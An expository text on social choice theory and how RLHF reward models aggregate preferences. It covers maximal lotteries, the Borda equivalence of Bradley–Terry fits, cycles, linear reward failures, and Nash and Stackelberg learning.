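- Against c, it wins if it is b and loses if it is a, so q must be at least p.

All three probabilities must therefore be equal, and each proposal has a one-third chance.

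Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) explain in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* that a maximal lottery always exists and is unique if the number of voters is odd. A Condorcet winner wins with certainty, so candidate a wins in the five-person example whether or not c stands.

They also prove that, under a few technical assumptions, this is the only rule that satisfies two conditions. The first is that if two separate groups of voters both choose the same lottery, the combined group chooses it too. The second is that if several variants replace one alternative, the other alternatives keep their chances, and the variants split the original's chance in the proportions they would get if they were the only alternatives. The Borda count satisfies the first condition but not the second.

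Brandl and Brandt assume that people prefer whichever of two lotteries is more likely to give them the better result. They show that comparing lotteries by their average majority margin is then the only rule that treats people equally and satisfies Arrow's IIA and a Pareto condition. The group's preferences between lotteries may still form cycles, but there is always a maximal lottery, meaning one that no other beats.

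When the margins in a three-way cycle differ, each alternative's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Among the three leading candidates in Minneapolis, Arab beat Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. This gives Worlobah a 72% chance, Arab 23% and Gordon 5%. Worlobah loses only to Gordon, who gets little weight because of the heavy loss to Arab. But the eight changed ballots that would have made Arab the Condorcet winner would also have raised Arab's chance to 100%. So when a cycle depends on a few votes, a recount could greatly change the probabilities.

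The probabilities can also serve as shares. In an example from Brandl and Brandt, 100 delegates choose between four budgets, three of which form a majority cycle. The maximal lottery gives the budgets in the cycle weights of 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, and the delegates can adopt the weighted average as their budget. This assumes that people have the simple preferences over mixtures described above, which don't allow for diminishing returns from spending more on one department.

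Brandl and colleagues accept that choosing an American president by lottery would be highly controversial. They think lotteries suit frequent, low-stakes decisions, such as where coworkers have lunch, because luck evens out over time. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) applies maximal lotteries to AI training.

Nobody can manipulate a maximal lottery when there is a Condorcet winner, but someone may be able to when there is a cycle. Electing the first choice on a randomly drawn ballot is always strategy-proof, but in the five-person example it would give b a 40% chance of winning even though a majority prefers a.

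### Choosing a way out

If the ballots produce no majority cycles or ties, the group can use the majority ranking. Otherwise, the best remedy depends on the group and the decision.

| Situation | Way out | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The group needs one winner, and one result in the cycle is much closer than the others | Split Cycle | A third alternative can affect which wins count |
| The group needs a full ranking, the list of alternatives is fixed, and nobody has a reason to misreport | Borda count | Adding a weak alternative can reverse the result |
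| The numbers share a unit, such as money or hours, and come from measurement | Adding them, or protecting the worst off | A common unit may not mean the same to everyone |
| People understand the grades in the same way | Median grades | The result can go against a majority |
| Every member must consent, and doing nothing is acceptable | Unanimity | Deadlock |
| Somebody has the authority to decide on other grounds | Shortlist | That person gains power |
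| The decision recurs, or the group can divide what it is choosing | Maximal lottery | People may not accept chance |

The group should choose a remedy before it opens the ballots. In Minneapolis, Split Cycle elects Arab, while the maximal lottery would probably elect Worlobah, so anyone who could choose between them after the count would strongly influence who won.

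## Learning one reward model from many people's preferences

Companies that train AI systems on people's judgements also combine many rankings into one, though they rarely call it voting. Most use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). One step of RLHF ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count, so it can overrule a majority even when everyone's preferences are single-peaked.

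### The procedure

1. The AI system writes two or more answers to a prompt, and a person, called a rater, says which is better. For *Llama 2* (2023), raters wrote the prompts themselves and chose between answers from two versions of the model. OpenAI has also asked raters to rank between four and nine answers at a time, which gives 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt.
2. The developer uses the comparisons to fit a *reward model*, a function that gives every answer a score and stands in for the raters during training. The usual method assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which a rater prefers answer y to answer z with probability e^r(y) / (e^r(y) + e^r(z)), where r is the score. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means a 73% chance. The fit picks the scores that make the raters' actual choices most likely.
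3. The developer trains the AI system to write answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

The second step is an aggregation rule in which the voters are the raters and the alternatives are the possible answers to one prompt. As *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) points out, the procedure assumes that a single reward function can represent everyone's preferences together. The Bradley–Terry model treats disagreement as noise around that function. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), Ge, Halpern and colleagues argue that this is suitable when people are estimating a fact, but not when their values differ.

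### Why the scores follow the Borda order

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that if raters compare all pairs equally often, the fitted scores rank the answers by Borda count. They assume unlimited data and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

In the proof, an answer's wins are the sum of the shares of people who prefer it to each of the other answers. This equals its Borda count divided by the number of people. At the best fit, the derivative of the likelihood is zero, which means that the wins predicted from the scores equal the actual wins for each answer. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the answer with more actual wins must have the higher score.

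In the Borda example, three of the five people rank A-B-C and two rank B-C-A. A has 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 wins, B has 0.4 + 1 = 1.4, and C has 0.4. The fitted scores are about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C.

| Comparison | People who prefer the first | Predicted by the scores |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

No set of scores matches all three percentages, so the fitted scores are a compromise, and they rank A and B against the majority's preference. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* uses the same example, with three colours as one-word answers.

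Training can then turn a small lead into near certainty. Suppose the AI system starts out giving each answer a third of the time. With a fairly strong penalty for changing its behaviour, it might end up giving B 51% of the time, A 38% and C 11%. With a penalty a tenth as strong, it would give B about 95% of the time.

These five rankings are single-peaked, so single-peaked raters don't make RLHF agree with the majority. The method never takes a majority vote.

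In Arrow's terms, the fit returns a complete and transitive ranking because scores are numbers. It handles every profile if the developer adds a small penalty on large scores. Without this penalty, an answer that everyone ranks first would have no finite best score. The fit satisfies weak Pareto and has no dictator, so it must violate IIA. Here, A would have scored higher than B if the raters had compared only those two answers.

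That matters more here than in an election because the AI system generates the candidate answers and may produce many variants of one idea. If C is a clumsier version of B, the system has given B an advantage by chance. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists sensitivity to such near-copies among the problems that RLHF inherits from the Borda count.

### Raters with something to gain

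Raters in RLHF can also gain by misreporting their preferences, as voters can under the Borda count. If two of A's three supporters misreport just one pair, claiming to prefer C to B, B's wins fall from 1.4 to 1.0 and A gets the highest score. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that raters can have an incentive to misreport whenever a developer pools their comparisons in this way.

Paid raters may not care enough about the result to try to sway it. Users whose feedback trains the system have more reason to. An organised group could also influence which comparisons the developer receives.

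Even when people compare answers honestly, training on their comparisons can cause harm, because the comparisons don't record how much each answer matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Training on users' feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but hurts the poorer ones badly.

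### One rater per comparison

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove a more favourable result in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*. They assume that exactly one person labels each pair of answers, since several raters per pair would multiply the cost. Under this assumption, the fitted scores put any Condorcet winner first and reproduce the full majority ranking if there is one.

With one label per pair, each comparison is a complete win or a complete loss, so an answer's Borda count is the number of other answers it beats. A Condorcet winner beats all of them, so it must come first. Every win counts the same, unlike in the five-person example, where B overtook A because B's unanimous win over C counted for more than either of A's narrow wins.

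But the "majority" on each pair is then one person. Suppose the developer picks one of the five people at random to label each pair. Everyone prefers B to C, so only the labels on the other two pairs can vary.

| Label for A and B | Label for A and C | Chance | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | A is better | 36% | A |
| A is better | C is better | 24% | Three-way tie |
| B is better | A is better | 24% | B |
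| B is better | C is better | 16% | B |

The scores agree with the labels in every row that has a winner, as the theorem guarantees. But A, the true majority winner, comes first only 36% of the time, while B comes first 40% of the time. A reward model learns from thousands of prompts at once, and if it scores answers to similar prompts similarly, the single labels average out and the wins return to 1.2, 1.4 and 0.4.

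Xiao and colleagues describe the good results from using one label per pair as largely incidental, and propose a more robust method for developers who can afford several raters per pair. The developer takes a majority vote on each pair, then fits the scores to the winners alone. This ranks answers by how many others each one beats, which is known as the Copeland rule.

With this change, single-peaked preferences do help. An odd number of raters with such preferences always has a transitive majority ranking, and the scores reproduce it. Adding or removing an answer then can't change the order of the rest. However, the change requires more labels. Five raters who each compare every pair of seven answers must supply 105 labels instead of 21.

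### How likely cycles are among AI answers

No reward model can agree with every majority when the majorities form a cycle, because no scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) show in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that if there are no cycles, some set of scores agrees with every majority. Such scores exist for the five-person example, although the Bradley–Terry fit doesn't produce them.

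Liu and colleagues prove that, with three or more raters, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. For example, if three people rank three answers at random, the chance of a cycle is 1 in 18. Thirty answers can be split into ten separate sets of three, so the chance of a cycle somewhere is at least about 44%. With 300 answers, it is at least about 99.7%.

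The result requires the number of answers to grow. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) describe it in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* as a result about a growing pool of raters, which is a different claim.

The conclusion depends on Liu and colleagues' assumption about how preferences arise. They assume that each person draws a ranking from a Luce model, whose positive weights can make some rankings more likely than others, but every ranking remains possible. The theorem therefore covers populations whose members tend strongly toward similar rankings, but not populations with a restricted domain, where some rankings never occur. If an odd number of raters have single-peaked preferences on the same axis, the chance of a cycle is zero however many answers they rank.

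A cycle also does little harm if it involves only bad answers. More worryingly, under the same model, the chance that a Condorcet winner exists falls towards zero as the number of answers grows. With three raters, the chance is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of answers, so a hundred times as many answers make a winner about a tenth as likely.

No published study appears to have measured how close the preferences in AI feedback data are to single-peaked, so we don't know which assumption is closer to the truth. The benchmark study by Gordienko and colleagues tested metrics rather than people. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, covers single-peaked preferences as a way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result and discusses what the theorem implies for RLHF.

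Most feedback data couldn't settle the question, because a useful test needs several people to rank the same three or more answers to the same prompt.

It also needs stable preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two RLHF datasets and found systematic inconsistency in the raters' responses. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's judgment of harmfulness on 18.6% of prompts. A cycle in such data might come from careless answers instead of conflicting values.

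AI raters can also produce cycles. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) proposes a way to resolve these cycles before training. The common practice is instead to reward each answer by its win rate, which is equivalent to its Borda count.

### Preferences that depend on learned features

Reward models describe each answer by a list of numbers, called features, and calculate its score from those instead of storing a separate score for each answer. This lets them score answers that no rater has seen.

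Ge and colleagues study the simplest version, which they call *linear social choice*. Each person gives every feature a fixed weight and ranks answers by the weighted sum, and the reward model must do the same. This is a severe domain restriction. With two features and ten answers, at most 90 of the 3,628,800 possible rankings can occur, compared with 512 for single-peaked preferences.

But it doesn't prevent cycles. With two features, people can rank any three answers in all six possible orders unless the three lie on a straight line. If no three answers lie on a line, Arrow's theorem still applies, as it did to sites on a map.

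When each answer could have any score, the fit satisfied weak Pareto. Ge and colleagues prove that restricting the reward model to be linear can break this property. Under the Bradley–Terry fit and a broad family of similar methods, a linear model can give one answer a lower score than another even when everybody prefers the first.

In an example adapted from their proof, the two features are detail and clarity, measured relative to an average answer. Two raters score each answer by adding its detail and clarity, while a third cares only about brevity and so prefers less detail.

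| Answer | Detail | Clarity | Raters 1 and 2 | Rater 3 | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.94 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.47 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| d (new) | −1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −0.47 |

The raters compare only a, b and c, and split two to one on every pair. The best-fitting reward model adds 0.47 points for each unit of detail and none for clarity, because detail alone accounts for those votes. The AI system later writes d, which all three raters would prefer to c, but d gets a lower reward than c.

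Asking the raters to compare c and d would help here, but Ge and colleagues construct cases where the data include the unanimous comparison and the fitted reward model still reverses it. They also show that taking a majority vote on each pair first doesn't solve the problem, because every linear rule that uses only the majority relation sometimes overrides a unanimous preference. They design a more elaborate rule that respects both unanimity and any majority ranking that a linear reward can express.

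### Written principles as voters

Developers sometimes replace raters' free choices with written principles. Anthropic, for instance, has had people judge answers by their helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and its Constitutional AI method uses a list of principles to guide comparisons. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) treats each principle as a voter that ranks answers by how well they follow it.

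Arrow's conditions differ in importance when the voters are principles rather than people. A principle can't misreport its ranking or be treated unfairly, so a developer may reasonably let harmlessness decide every conflict, which would make it a dictator in Arrow's sense. Weak Pareto becomes more important because three principles often all agree, whereas a thousand people rarely do, and it's hard to defend a higher reward for an answer that is less helpful, less honest and more harmful.

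Hollender and Kraiczy show that a more flexible reward model can still override a unanimous preference. For a polynomial reward function of any degree, there are comparisons for which the best fit does this. The same holds for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, within suitable limits on their parameters. Three voters and two features are enough in both cases. Each network size fails on some dataset, but a larger network might still succeed on a given dataset.

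The right set of comparisons can also avoid the problem. The difference between two answers has a direction and a length in the space of features. A comparison has more influence on the fit when this difference is longer or points in a direction that many comparisons share. In the example above, every comparison involved more detail, and none favoured clarity at the expense of detail. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that if the comparisons cover all directions evenly and have equal length, a linear reward always respects unanimity, even for answers that nobody has compared. The result otherwise requires only mild conditions on the fitting method and at least two voters with different priorities.

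This holds because, when coverage is even, symmetry makes a voter's disagreement with a reward function of a given size depend only on the angle between the voter's weights and the function's. If the function went against a unanimous preference, some rotation would bring it closer to every voter, so it couldn't have been the best fit.

Developers can equalise the lengths by rescaling. Achieving even coverage is much harder, particularly with thousands of features, and may require reweighting the data or collecting more. Even coverage also doesn't ensure agreement with the majority. Hollender and Kraiczy question whether such agreement is desirable here, since a change from 49% to 51% would then swing the reward from one voter's priorities to the other's. A developer balancing principles may prefer a compromise.

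### More features, more visible disagreement

Adding features makes it easier to tell answers apart, but it can also reveal majority preferences that no set of scores can match. Dong and colleagues give an example in which two-thirds of people prefer the first answer to the second, two-thirds the second to the third, and two-thirds the third to the first.

If the reward model uses only one feature, and the first and third answers are identical on it, the model must give them equal scores. It then predicts an even split between them, although a two-thirds majority prefers one to the other. Adding a second feature that separates all three answers still doesn't let the model match all three majorities. To match a two-thirds majority, the preferred answer must score about 0.69 points higher than the other, and because the three majorities form a cycle, each answer would have to score higher than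 itself.

Dong and colleagues prove that a reward model's avoidable error divides exactly into these two parts, one from merging answers that people distinguish and one from preferences that no scores fit. Under mild assumptions, adding features never raises the lower bound on the first part or reduces the lower bound on the second. In experiments with ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and comparisons of AI answers, the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features.

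This doesn't mean that extra features create conflict. In the three-answer example, the best fit predicts an even split on every pair whether the model uses one feature or two, so the total error is the same and only its cause changes. In principle, a reward model can give an unhelpful feature no weight, so if adding features increases the total error, the likely causes are limited data, imperfect training or restrictions on the scores.

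### Alternatives to a single score

Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced *Nash learning from human feedback*, which replaces scores with an estimate of how likely a rater is to prefer one answer to another. Two copies of the AI system then compete to write the answer that raters would prefer. Without a penalty for changing the system's behaviour, the equilibrium is a maximal lottery.

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) describes a game in which two players move in turn. The leader gives an answer, then the follower sees it and tries to improve on it. The leader therefore chooses the answer that loses by the smallest margin to its strongest rival.

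Suppose 40% of people rank A-B-C, 35% rank B-C-A and 25% rank C-A-B. Then 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A. The methods give different results when there is no penalty for changing behaviour.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| RLHF, with all pairs compared equally often | B |
| Nash learning | A 50%, B 20%, C 30% |
| Stackelberg learning | A from the leader, then C from the follower |

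If a user rejects C as well, the follower offers B, so the three attempts include every user's favorite answer. In experiments on language models, the follower's answers did better than those from RLHF and Nash learning, while the leader's were about as good as those from Nash learning.

Pásztor and colleagues also point out that the RLHF result depends on which pairs the raters compared. If no one compares A with C, A gets the highest score. If no one compares A with B, B does, and if no one compares B with C, C does. Whoever selects the pairs has the same kind of power over the result as the grant panel's chair, who set the order of votes.

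Liu and colleagues prove that Nash learning mixes several answers exactly when there is no Condorcet winner, and they see this as a way to preserve minority preferences. But the mixing comes from cycles among majorities. If 51% of people prefer one of two answers, Nash learning never gives the answer the other 49% prefer. Single-peaked preferences would guarantee a single winner like this for any odd number of raters.

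A developer who wants variety can aim for it directly. Xiao and colleagues suggest that if people split 60–40 between two answers, the AI system might give the first answer 60% of the time and the second 40%. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes rules that give groups influence in proportion to their size, and shows that these rules agree with a majority ranking only in a limiting case.

Other methods still use scores, but more than one set. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists personalisation and MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the reward of the group with the lowest reward, among methods that make the aggregation rule more explicit. But comparing groups' rewards requires a common scale. In a Bradley–Terry fit, people who answer inconsistently get smaller gaps between scores, so inconsistent answers can look like weak preferences.

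Siththaranjan and colleagues instead estimate a range of possible scores for each answer. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Wide ranges showed where the two goals conflicted, and penalising answers with wide ranges made the reward model much less likely to favour answers to *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a system into ignoring its safety training.

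A reward model can also give each person an ideal point in the space of features and score answers by how close they are to it. Linear preferences are the extreme case in which the ideal point is infinitely far away. With one feature, preferences based on ideal points are single-peaked, and the developer could use the median ideal point. With two or more, they are Euclidean and can produce cycles, as they did among the library sites. Ideal points are therefore more useful for giving each person a different answer, which avoids aggregation, than for finding one answer for everybody.

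### Whether Arrow's theorem limits alignment

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, argues from the impossibility theorems that no democratic process can use RLHF to align an AI system with everyone. Mishra takes Arrow's theorem to mean that no single voting rule is the right one, so two companies with similar raters could end up with differently aligned systems. Mishra recommends that developers publish their voting rules and build systems for particular groups of users.

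The recommendations are sensible, but the theorem is not enough to support the argument. It implies a dictator only for rules that satisfy IIA and cover an unrestricted domain. RLHF doesn't satisfy IIA, and the Borda count gives every rater equal weight. A developer can reasonably object to the effects of near-copies or misreporting, but other rules can reduce these specific faults.

Mishra also relies on Amartya Sen's 1970 theorem that no rule accepting every possible combination of rankings can both respect unanimous preferences and let at least two people each decide some private matter. In Mishra's illustration, an AI system can call a political party fascist (1), deny that it is (2) or say that the matter is complicated (3). One rater ranks the answers 3-1-2 and gets to decide between 1 and 3. The other ranks them 2-3-1 and gets to decide between 2 and 3.

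These rankings create no conflict, because the order 2-3-1 respects both raters' rights and their only unanimous preference, for 3 over 1. The conflict appears if the second rater's ranking is 1-2-3, because then 3 must beat 1, 2 must beat 3, and both raters prefer 1 to 2. Sen's theorem constrains a system that must give everyone the same answer, but a system that can answer each user differently can leave private matters to them, much as Mishra proposes.

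Vincent Conitzer and colleagues take a more constructive view of the same theory, arguing in a 2024 position paper that social choice should guide how developers deal with diverse feedback. Interconnects' *reinventing llm alignment*, a blog post about the paper, welcomes this as a way to make the goals of training more transparent. The work of Ge and colleagues is an example, since they used conditions like Arrow's to find a specific fault and then designed a rule without it.

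Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, caution that results about elections need adjusting before they apply to RLHF. Every voter in an election can rank a short list of candidates, but raters see only a few of the endless possible answers to a prompt.

Some researchers judge RLHF by how useful the resulting system is on average instead of by Arrow's conditions. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 conference paper, proves that RLHF can come close to the best possible average usefulness, even when users disagree, if the answers in the training data resemble those that the system gave before RLHF. A mismatch causes some unavoidable loss, which is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025), however, shows that even unlimited, error-free comparisons can provide too little information to find a nearly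 optimal system. It finds that this mainly hinders training in reasoning and matters less for instruction following and safety.
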